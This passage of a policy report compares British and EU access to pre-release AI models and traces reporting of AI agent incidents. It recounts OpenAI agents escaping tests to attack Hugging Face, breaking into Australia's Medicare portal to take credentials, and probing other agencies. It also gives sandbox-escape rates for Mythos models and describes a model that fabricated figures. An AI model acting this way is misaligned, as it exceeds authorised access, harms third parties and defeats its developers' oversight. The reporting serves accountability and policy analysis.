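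American agencies that received such a model a few weeks early could look for flaws in their own systems and repair them before others exploited them. The June order created a clearinghouse to coordinate this kind of work and distribute the patches. Allies would benefit too, since they run much of the same software, so on this view Britain loses little by getting the model later. Each extra organisation that holds the model during those weeks also adds to the risk of a leak, and AISI tests some models with safety filters switched off. An American official could also have pointed to the July incident in AISI's own cyber test.

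The British government replied that the risks cross borders and that no country can deal with them alone, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The practical argument for giving foreign testers access before launch is that companies can still address the vulnerabilities they find before release. In March the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that AISI had found many vulnerabilities in models, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had then addressed before release, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

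Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said that AISI had more overall capacity than CAISI, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. If that makes AISI the better tester, withholding the model would also have left the United States less informed about its own models. Chatham House had similarly argued after the June episode that shutting out allied institutes weakens the evidence needed in a shared crisis and does nothing to prepare the United States for one.

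The security argument supports a short head start for agencies that use the time to patch their systems, but it does not explain why AISI could not run its tests during the same weeks, under the same confidentiality, unless American officials saw the institute itself as a security risk. The official who spoke to Politico did not say that, and began the explanation with "because they're American companies", which is a claim about which country the models belong to.

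### Why a request was enough

The government's action in June required a statute, a regulation and a signed letter. Journalists could publish the letter, lawyers could analyze it, and Legion could sue over it. The September request apparently involved no statute, regulation or letter. AISI's testing is voluntary, so a developer can decline it without breaking the law or explaining why. A government can therefore stop the testing just by asking a company that has good reason to agree.

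Anthropic was in court with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a risk to the military supply chain. It was also preparing to go public, and the Commerce Department had just forced its best models offline. RUSI had noted in the summer that governments can also order companies to provide what they offer voluntarily. A company that knows this may act before it is ordered to.

An informal request is also hard to contest because it need not have published criteria or an end date. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that in September groups on the American left and right were still asking the administration to publish its AI security framework. British officials similarly could not point to any rule for when AISI would get its turn.

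Critics of this arrangement want firmer rights. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it would not have helped with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering to anyone there. A paper from the University of Surrey recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access with one another instead of relying on commercial contracts. Such a guarantee could cover a model like Mythos 5.1, but the government that gave it could withdraw it.

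### The position since October

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its position. According to NDTV Profit, Narayan confirmed the next day that Britain had worked with the American government so that AISI would "retain access" to the most powerful models before release. He said the institute was already evaluating the latest generation and named Gemini 4 Argon as an example. Argon is a Google model, and the reported request had gone to OpenAI and Anthropic, so his example did not show that either company had resumed sharing.

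AISI tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released them on 9 November, Help Net Security reports. The Next Web had suggested in September that the withholding of Mythos 5.1 would look like an exception if Anthropic's next frontier model reached AISI before release. The withholding now does look like an exception, leaving aside Opus 5.5, whose status is unclear. Anthropic has also widened access to Mythos itself and invites organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

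As of early December, AISI appears to have regained access on the same voluntary basis as before. Asked whether the understanding would last, Narayan said that a country relying on another's technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He was nevertheless confident that AISI would be able to test the latest generation.

### What the delay cost

There is no published figure for the testing time or findings that AISI lost, and the dates give only a rough idea. The June controls lasted 18 days. Another 41 days passed between the launch of Mythos 5.1 and Narayan's speech, and it is not public whether AISI ever tested that model. Reports of the September request and its reversal came 17 days apart, but it is not known how long before the first report the request was made. Outsiders cannot work out the rest because the British government's policy is to give no "running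 commentary" on which models AISI tests, as Narayan told Parliament in an answer that Parallel Parliament reproduces.

Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain an agent. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5.1, the version that AISI missed, used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 21% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. AISI had just investigated real unauthorised actions by Mythos 5, so it would have known what to look for in Mythos 5.1. It is impossible to say whether it would have found anything that Anthropic and the American testers did not.

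The loss to Britain would be smaller if American testers had shared their results. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic gave comparable American organisations access to Mythos 5.1, so such results probably existed. It is not public whether CAISI shared any findings on this model with AISI under their 2024 agreement.

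## The EU's AI Act and access to American models

The European Union's AI Act obliges developers to assess their most capable models and report serious incidents, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine those that fail to comply. Britain's AISI depends on companies' goodwill. Despite its legal powers, the EU got access to most of the American models of 2026 later than Britain did, although it could press the companies for answers about accidents in a way that AISI cannot.

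### What developers must tell the AI Office

The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Article 53 of the *EU AI Act* requires every provider, usually the developer, to keep technical documentation and give it to the Office or national authorities on request. Models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold, count as posing systemic risk. Article 55 also requires their providers to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make them misbehave, to assess and reduce risks at Union level, and to report serious incidents to the Office "without undue delay".

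These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). The Commission's power to enforce them began on 2 August 2026.

The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* fills in much of the detail. Independent experts led by Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues (2025) wrote it, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it. A company that does not sign must follow harmonised European standards, which are delayed, or show the Commission another adequate means of compliance, as activeMind.legal explains.

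Signatories send the AI Office a safety and security report before they place a model on the market. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the report includes the risks the company identified, its measures against them, the model's behaviour and any external evaluations. Because the deadline depends on a market launch, a developer that offers a model only to selected American organisations may not have to send one.

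The Code also gives companies two days to report that a model has led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to the law firm BCLP. However, another firm, Latham & Watkins, finds that the Code leaves the criteria for reporting a serious incident unclear. If an agent left its test environment without doing damage, one company might conclude that it had to report this and another might not.

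Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from providers, evaluate their models itself and fine them. A regulation that took effect on 10 August sets out how providers must give technical access to their models and how the Commission appoints independent experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The Commission also reserves the right to interview companies' staff and has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to Fortune (2026).

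Sources disagree on whether the Office can keep a model off the European market. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, told MLex (2026) that it cannot and that fines are its strongest power. The Next Web had reported in August that it can restrict market access.

### Mythos Preview goes to London first

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but limited access to 12 large American technology companies and about 40 other organisations, because it feared that attackers would use the model to find software flaws. AISI tested the model and published an assessment the following week. Politico asked eight European national cybersecurity agencies about their contact with Anthropic. Only Germany's agency said it was in talks with the company, and it had not been able to test the model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*.

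Semafor reported that Anthropic had denied EU regulators access. Lucilla Sioli, who directs the AI Office, gave a milder account to members of the European Parliament on 6 May, saying that the Office had held discussions with Anthropic but had not obtained access. LaCasse writes in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that Anthropic had also declined to meet members of the Parliament and officials from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

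Laura Caroli, who helped draft the AI Act, told Politico that the EU had been sidelined because Anthropic had not released the model on the EU market. Even if Anthropic had released it there, the Commission could not have enforced a duty under the Act in April. But Britain had no such law either, so the gap in the Act cannot explain why AISI did better than the EU.

The Decoder attributes AISI's success to its technical staff. The institute had more than 100 of them and £100 million in public money, and it had tested at least 16 models. The AI Office had more than 125 employees in total and had struggled to hire, partly because of rigid pay scales. Pisonero Hernández reports that by June only 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. A company that handed over a dangerous model therefore had less reason to expect useful findings from the AI Office than from AISI.

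Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos in late May. The two sides then had to settle the terms, including what access Anthropic would gain to EU systems through the model, according to diena.lt's *„Anthropic“ suteikė ES prieigą prie DI modelio „Mythos*. Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos*, though its headline was premature, reports, citing CNBC, that Anthropic also told the Commission it needed the American government's permission to share the model. American export controls in June then complicated the talks, and foreign institutions' access to Mythos remained unresolved even after Washington eased the controls.

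### Access in September, and on what basis

On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it. ENISA, like AISI, did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

The timing makes it plausible that the AI Act produced this access. In May, Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said that the Commission would ensure that it got access, "if needed", once its enforcement powers started. In June, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, also said that access would become mandatory where necessary. Anthropic knew that the Commission would soon be able to require access. ENISA got access 39 days after the enforcement powers started.

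Most of the other evidence suggests that access was negotiated. Anthropic made its offer more than two months before the powers took effect, and the American restrictions account for part of the delay. When Regnier announced the result, he credited "constructive engagement" and cited no legal power. Gouin-Peyrot (2026), in *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5*, reports that the Commission did not say whether regulatory pressure had been decisive. The model also went to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, rather than to the AI Office, which enforces the Act. If the Commission had compelled access, it would presumably have asked for the newest version as well, unless it doubted that the Act covered a model that nobody in Europe could buy.

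OpenAI acted differently under the same law. It began a limited preview of its security model on 7 May (OpenAI, *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, 2026). Within days it had offered the model to European businesses, governments, cybersecurity authorities and EU bodies, including the AI Office, according to Quartz (2026). Gouin-Peyrot reports that OpenAI's later model, GPT-6 Astra, reached ENISA in about a week, compared with five months for Mythos.

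OpenAI had commercial reasons to be generous, since it was presenting itself as the alternative to a rival that had kept Europe waiting. Its offer in May was also meant mainly to help Europeans defend their systems, and did not amount to letting a regulator test a model with its safeguards off. But both companies had signed the Code and faced the same enforcement date, so the difference in what they gave the EU came from their own choices and from the American government.

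### Questions about escaped agents

The Act has had more visible effects on incident reporting. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. Commission officials said on 31 July that both companies had told them before telling the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The duty to report serious incidents had applied for a year, but the Commission could not fine companies for failing to report until 2 August.

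In a third case, four outside researchers found that between 11 May and 2 July, thousands of agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems had used DseWiki, a German website for developers, to store results and leave tips for later agents. Some also tried to exploit security flaws in the site. The researchers counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026).

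The Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had filed an incident report about the website. According to CNA's *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*, Regnier would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI filed it promptly or only once journalists had the story.

By then the Commission had sent formal requests for information to more than 30 AI companies. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

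On 6 November the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about how many incidents had happened, which models were involved and which incidents had taken place in Europe. Virkkunen explained why in an interview covered by ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The companies had filed reports, but these did not give the Commission the whole picture, and it had learned of some cases from the press. Reporting deadlines also do not help when a developer has not noticed an incident, and Virkkunen said that companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

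Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI that month, or possibly in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported that the Commission was officially still assessing the companies' replies.

### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

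Any investigation will probably depend on whether an exemption applies. The Act does not cover research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the definition of a general-purpose model also excludes these uses. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face involved unreleased models in a test. On a plain reading, OpenAI could argue that the Act did not yet impose any duties.

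The European Commission's first answer is that internal use of a model may already count as placing it on the market. Its *General FAQ* applies the rules to models used in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the Union. The Commission told MLex that tests like those of OpenAI and Anthropic might qualify and that it would decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this did not provide enough legal certainty.

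The second answer depends on the escape itself. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said the rules would not apply during testing but would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face. The Act's wording gives this some support, since the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, made a similar argument to MLex, saying that an agent that leaves a controlled environment cannot fall outside the law.

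If internal testing can count as market placement, the AI Office can ask for a developer's risk assessment before anything goes wrong. If the law applies only once an agent escapes, the Office gets an accident report but has no right to learn about near misses contained within the laboratory. Bloomberg's sources described a theory closer to the first reading, in which the incidents amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The companies may well contest this theory, and no court has yet ruled on it.

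### Do duties bring in more than goodwill?

The Act arguably discourages candour. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their summer incidents before anyone else knew, and may now face fines over them. A cautious lawyer might advise the next company to say less. The Commission maintains that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* questions whether this principle will hold in practice. A developer could also avoid many of the Act's duties by keeping its best models out of Europe.

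The counterargument is that voluntary disclosure can stop at any time, as it did for Britain with Mythos 5.1. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who helped lead work on the Code, told Politico during the Mythos affair that he was deeply concerned that companies rather than regulators were deciding how to handle such risks.

For access to models, neither the British nor the European approach was reliable.

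| Model | Britain, by voluntary agreement | EU, with the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | AISI tested it | No access reported in the spring |
| Mythos 5 | AISI tested it, with an interruption in June | ENISA had access by 10 September |
| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | No access before launch | No access for ENISA |
| GPT-6 Astra | AISI tested it before public release | ENISA had access after about a week |

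Britain got access before the EU in three of the four cases, and neither got access in the other. The comparison is a little unfair to the EU, because the Act's powers were in force only for the later cases. Still, it doesn't support the idea that a legal duty by itself gives foreign testers access to a model. AISI's expertise and its relationships with the developers seem to have mattered more.

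The record on incidents suggests that legal duties work better than voluntary disclosure. When the AI Office found the companies' voluntary documents inadequate, it could demand better ones, and both companies answered its first requests. AISI has no comparable power. Such power does not guarantee full disclosure, since the Commission had to learn some information from newspapers, but a regulator that can ask again is better placed to discover what a first report left out.

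There is little sign so far that the Act has deterred disclosure. In November, three months after the enforcement powers began, Virkkunen said that the companies were reporting incidents. Anthropic did keep Mythos Preview out of the EU market, but it also withheld the model from the American public, citing security. The deterrent effect may appear only after the Commission fines a company for an incident it reported itself.

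### Where the reports go next

Article 55 applies Article 78's confidentiality rules to everything providers submit under it, including trade secrets. Under *Recital 167*, authorities should protect intellectual property, business secrets, investigations and national security. The recital concerns trust between Union and national authorities and does not mention foreign ones. Whether the AI Office could give an incident report to AISI or CAISI therefore depends on how Article 78 treats authorities outside the Union.

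Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticises the Act for failing to distinguish between publishing information and disclosing it to a regulator that must by law keep it secret. Sharing information with a foreign safety institute fits neither category neatly. The institute could promise the same secrecy as a European authority, but a company that reported to EU regulators may never have agreed to let the institute see what it submitted.

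The known exchanges have stayed within EU institutions. The Commission is working with ENISA on the incidents, and on 9 October it convened its Scientific Panel to discuss models that had escaped control. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, and the European Commission says each has signed a declaration of confidentiality. Bengio, who works in Canada, is a member, so he could learn about a case on the panel that he would not be free to discuss with the Canadian government.

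The incidents Virkkunen described to the panel included attacks on Australian and American organisations as well as European ones, so at least two other governments have a direct interest in what the companies tell Brussels.

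## The OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal, and national incident reporting

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a statistics website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it from OpenAI in September. There is no sign that any government withheld the information. OpenAI took about a month to pass on what it had found, and no law clearly obliged it to tell Australia. The agency that received the warning took several more days to act on it.

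### What the agent did

OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not plan to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. One task was to research how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figures and took actions OpenAI had not authorised. It gained non-public access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal that the agency Services Australia runs for researchers. It then ran commands, reviewed source code, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces much of the company's later account.

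Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a statistics agency, before it targeted the Medicare portal. The article draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November. OpenAI's review also found that agents had used an exposed access key at Victoria's health department and had obtained configuration data and logs from the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales. TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful* reports a later admission that a model researching wildfires had used crafted queries to work out details of a database at the New South Wales parks service.

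Some experts doubted that the Medicare case was a hack. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, examined archived versions of the portal and found that it had allowed guest access since March 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The site's code sent queries to an address that required no login, and the files the agent supposedly wrote may have been chart images the portal generated for every visitor. This innocent explanation now seems less likely. OpenAI's fuller statement, released after The Record's analysis, mentions commands and credentials, and the tabled documents show that Services Australia's own testers helped confirm a vulnerability. But by early October neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs, so outsiders could not check either version.

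### Who knew, and when

The agent entered the portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, Australian time. The gap is usually given as 84 days, which counts from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email. On either country's calendar it was 83 days. One news agency report put the breach in July, which would make the gap 71 days at most. The Associated Press story in Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) carries a correction to 18 June.

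OpenAI did not notice the breach at the time. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company searched what Information Age describes as billions of training and evaluation runs. Its security team had documented the Medicare case by 12 August, 29 days before the email. In early September Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who did not mention the breach, though he may not have known of it.

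The email went to an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. OpenAI said its model had run commands on the server without an account or password, and offered to brief the agency and supply evidence. It also said its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. Eighteen days later, the company said publicly that the model had retrieved credentials, among other things. Australian officials who relied on the first notice would have underestimated what the agent had taken.

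Services Australia's security staff found the email about 36 hours after it arrived, in a daily sweep of the inbox. They began checking the vulnerability on Monday 14 September. On Tuesday they confirmed it, and the agency told the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber intelligence service. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it nine days after the email. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, reports that Services Australia did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September. Officials held a technical briefing with the company that day. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for the agency, said that until then the government had not been confident it knew what OpenAI's agent had been doing.

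Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in New York on 24 September, after a call with Altman. The tabled messages show that government staff had worried that OpenAI would make the breach public before they were ready. OpenAI had told Victoria's health department on the same day it told Services Australia, but it told the New South Wales bureau only on 18 September and the Institute of Health and Welfare on the day of Albanese's announcement.

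### Did another government know first?

Nothing public shows that another government knew of the Medicare breach before Australia did. But by 7 September, at least three days before Australia received its email, the European Commission had OpenAI's report on a similar incident at DseWiki, the German website where the company's agents had been active in the same weeks. The report is confidential, so it is unclear whether it would have led a reader to check other countries' websites.

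American agencies are the other parties that might have alerted Australia. According to FBC News' *Government’s AI hack reveal all in the timing*, Albanese later said that there had been dozens of other cases, and that he had not known about them when he made his announcement. The targets included websites of the US commerce department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. If US officials learned of these intrusions during the summer, a warning to the Australian government might have prompted Services Australia to check its own logs. There is no public record of when they learned, and no evidence that the US government asked OpenAI to delay telling Australia, though it reportedly asked the company to delay giving models to Britain.

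### Three causes of delay

The Australian Signals Directorate heard of the breach 88 days after it happened. For the first 54 of those days, OpenAI had not documented the case, and perhaps nobody knew about it. A reporting deadline would not have shortened those 54 days, because deadlines normally start when a company discovers an incident. Better monitoring might have, and OpenAI says its current systems would have caught the activity and alerted staff at once. Services Australia could also have noticed an intruder on its own server, and the government's inquiry will examine why Australian agencies did not.

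OpenAI was responsible for the next 29 days of delay. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company apologises for its handling of the incident. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI had wanted to finish investigating before giving agencies a detailed account, and it now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Waiting can be reasonable because a hasty notice may be wrong, but this notice was still incomplete after a month of investigation, and the vulnerability stayed open to anyone else who found it. White, in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*, reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee that staff chose the inbox because they thought of the breach as a technical matter and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. Kwon said that, in hindsight, they should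 have gone directly to government officials.

The lack of a reporting deadline also mattered during this month. California's deadline of 15 days from discovery would have expired on 27 August, two weeks before the email. The 72-hour deadline in New York's new law would have expired on 15 August. Both dates assume that OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August, the latest possible date, and that the rule covered the incident.

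Services Australia accounted for the last five days of the delay, a small share of the total, and spent part of that time confirming that the warning was genuine. It then waited another week before asking OpenAI for the evidence the company had offered. A named contact for AI incidents would have saved at least the day and a half that the email went unread. Any duty to notify a foreign government will work only if that government has an office that reads the notifications promptly.

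### Which law required OpenAI to tell Australia?

Probably no Australian law required OpenAI to report the incident. Australia's data-breach scheme requires an organisation to notify the privacy regulator and the people affected when someone gains access to personal information it holds and serious harm is likely. The country's critical-infrastructure law requires operators to report cyber incidents, the most serious within 12 hours. Both laws put the duty on the organisation that suffered the breach. Legislators presumably had criminals in mind, who do not report themselves, and did not provide for an intruder that is a company with an interest in disclosing the breach.

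Criminal law offers little more, since offences of unauthorised access generally depend on intent and OpenAI says it intended none of this. A government taskforce will decide whether the company broke Australian law, but officials' early view was that it probably had not, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, which cites the broadcaster ABC. Carly Kind, Australia's privacy commissioner, said, however, that AI companies have largely ignored how far existing cybersecurity rules already apply to them. Those rules may well have required OpenAI to control its agents better, but that is different from a duty to tell a foreign government when an agent gets out.

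OpenAI's home state, California, does have an incident law. SB 53 has applied since January 2026 and covers four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first is theft of or tampering with a model's weights that results in death or injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The third is a loss of control that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Medicare agent hurt nobody, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that it deceived OpenAI, so California probably had no right to a report either.

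New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The US government's AI task force set a reporting requirement only in October 2026, a month after the email. Britain's government introduced a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025, which would tighten reporting by essential services, data centres and large IT providers. Like the Australian laws, the bill puts the duty to report mainly on the organisation under attack. In 2024, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, proposed that the government build a reporting system specifically for AI incidents, starting with AI in its own public services.

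Andrew Charlton, Australia's assistant minister for technology, said that incident reports must be timely, complete and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's had failed on all three counts. The government intended to introduce its own bill by the end of 2026 and pass it early in 2027. The bill would toughen penalties and make developers accountable for what their agents do.

The table compares these rules with the framework that OpenAI wrote for itself.

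| Regime | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality | Duty to tell the affected foreign state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | State Office of Emergency Services; another suitable authority in urgent cases | Exempt from public-records requests; anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 | None |
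| New York, RAISE Act (as amended) | Broadly as in California | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Office publishes yearly reports | None |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (as introduced) | Significant incidents at essential services, data centres and IT providers | 24 hours for a first notice, 72 hours for a full one | Sector regulator and National Cyber Security Centre | Reports go to authorities; some providers must alert customers | None for AI developers |
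| Australia's planned AI law | For the bill to define | Prompt; for the bill to define | For the bill to define | For the bill to define | For the bill to define |
| OpenAI's own framework | Any misaligned behaviour that the company decides to disclose | Six or 12 business days; none for complex cases | The public | Company decides what to publish | None, though it may notify third parties |

California's emergency office may pass reports to the federal government, but the law makes no provision for sharing them with foreign governments. Even under a stricter SB 53, OpenAI's report would have gone to the state and perhaps to the federal government, and Australia would have had to rely on an American official deciding to pass it on.

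### The company's own rules

OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, six days after the email and eight days before Albanese's announcement. In it, the company promises regular disclosure and includes six reports on earlier cases. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes all six, and none is the Medicare breach. In the most similar case, a model looking for a company's earnings searched for exposed access keys, used them without permission, and made up the figures when it still could not get them.

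Any OpenAI employee can flag a case. Safety staff then establish what happened, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether to disclose it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases go on a slow track, which has no timetable and may include notifying third parties.

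The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face attack would have gone on the slow track. The Medicare breach presumably would have too, since it also involved someone else's computers. The framework thus sets no deadline for cases in which an agent has entered a foreign government's systems, although it does set deadlines for the cases that matter least to those governments. On the 12-day track, OpenAI would have had to publish the Medicare case by 28 August.

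The framework covers more behaviour than the statutes. OpenAI counts as misalignment any behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints, whether or not anyone is hurt. But the company decides which cases to disclose. It told the Institute of Health and Welfare about its agents' activity two weeks after the first notice to Services Australia. It explained that the case fell below its disclosure threshold, which it has not specified, because the agents appeared to have obtained only public data.

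Kwon told the Australian committee in October that OpenAI had since made its reporting of data security incidents immediate. If the company keeps to that, it has closed the 29-day gap without any new law, but it can reverse the policy as easily as it adopted it. OpenAI is also developing ways to report safety and security incidents to the American government, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. A good reporting channel to Washington would help Americans, but it could delay reports to other countries if OpenAI came to think that telling its own government was enough.

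### A common form for incidents

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, has tried to make incident reports comparable across borders. Its common reporting framework, published in February 2025, has 29 fields in eight groups, and seven of the fields are mandatory. A report on the Medicare breach would read roughly as follows.

| Group of fields | What they record | The Medicare breach |
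|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata | Title, description, date, place and sources | Unauthorised access to a statistics portal in Australia, 18 or 19 June 2026 depending on the time zone |
| Harm details | Kind and severity of harm, actual or potential | No known injury or loss; exposure of internal files and credentials |
| People and planet | Who was affected, and which principles for responsible AI were at stake | Services Australia; no patient, as far as anyone knows; security and accountability |
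| Economic context | Industry and business function | Government health administration |
| Data and input | The data that the system learned from or used | Public web pages, then non-public files |
| AI model | Type and characteristics of the model | Experimental internal model without full safeguards |
| Task and output | What the system was doing, and how autonomously | Research on medicine spending, with no human approving each step |
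| Other information | Anything else that helps explain the case | Dispute over whether the portal was open to guests |

A regulator in another country could learn a lot from the rows on the model and its task, which describe an agent with weakened safeguards that met an obstacle during routine research and broke into the portal. The same thing could happen at any statistics office. The email to Services Australia dealt mainly with the portal's vulnerability, and that information is useful to only one agency.

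The form is voluntary, and neither California nor New York requires companies to use it. The OECD runs a public monitor that collects AI incidents and hazards from news reports. The European Commission said in 2025 that it wanted its guidance on incidents with high-risk AI systems to fit the OECD's work. The other well-known collection, the AI Incident Database, comes from a non-profit organisation that takes public submissions and also relies heavily on the press. Services Australia could not have learned of the incident from a database built on news coverage, because there was no coverage until the prime minister spoke.

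### One breach, several possible records

A common form also doesn't settle whether an event should be recorded at all. The OECD counts an event as an AI incident only if it leads to actual harm to health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm an "AI hazard". The Medicare breach looks more like a hazard, because the agent took no patient records and interrupted no service. But an official who considered the theft of credentials a harm to property might well file it as an incident.

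The World Internet Conference similarly defines an incident by its consequences, such as physical injury, disruption to critical infrastructure, infringement of rights or property loss. A regulator in China or elsewhere who applied that definition strictly could exclude the breach. It would not count in California either. The decisive fact under Australia's data-breach scheme is that the files held no personal information. OpenAI's framework would count the breach as misalignment, because its only test is whether the model did something it should not have done.

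New York's RAISE Act shows how much depends on the wording of a definition. The version that the state legislature passed in June 2025 counted a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" as an incident if this was demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. Under that version, a regulator could have argued that an agent that would break into a government server to answer a trivial question might do the same at a power company. OpenAI could have replied that a statistics portal has little to do with mass casualties. The amended law follows California's definition, which leaves much less room for the regulator's argument.

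The failed attempt at the Institute of Health and Welfare is the hardest to classify. OpenAI judged the activity there too minor to disclose, and Marles initially described the contacts with agencies other than Services Australia as "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The tabled documents, however, connect the failed attempt to the successful one, saying that the agent tried one agency's defences, failed, and moved on to the next. A regulator looking for patterns would want both recorded together, since only a prompt report of a failed attempt can arrive before a successful one. None of the statutes in the table clearly requires an AI developer to report failed attempts promptly.

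## The US–China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The agreement is narrower than anything Britain and the United States have tried together, and by early December there was no public sign that the channel was working. It is still useful to study because the two governments promised to share a little safety information while competing openly over the technology.

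### From Geneva to Mythos

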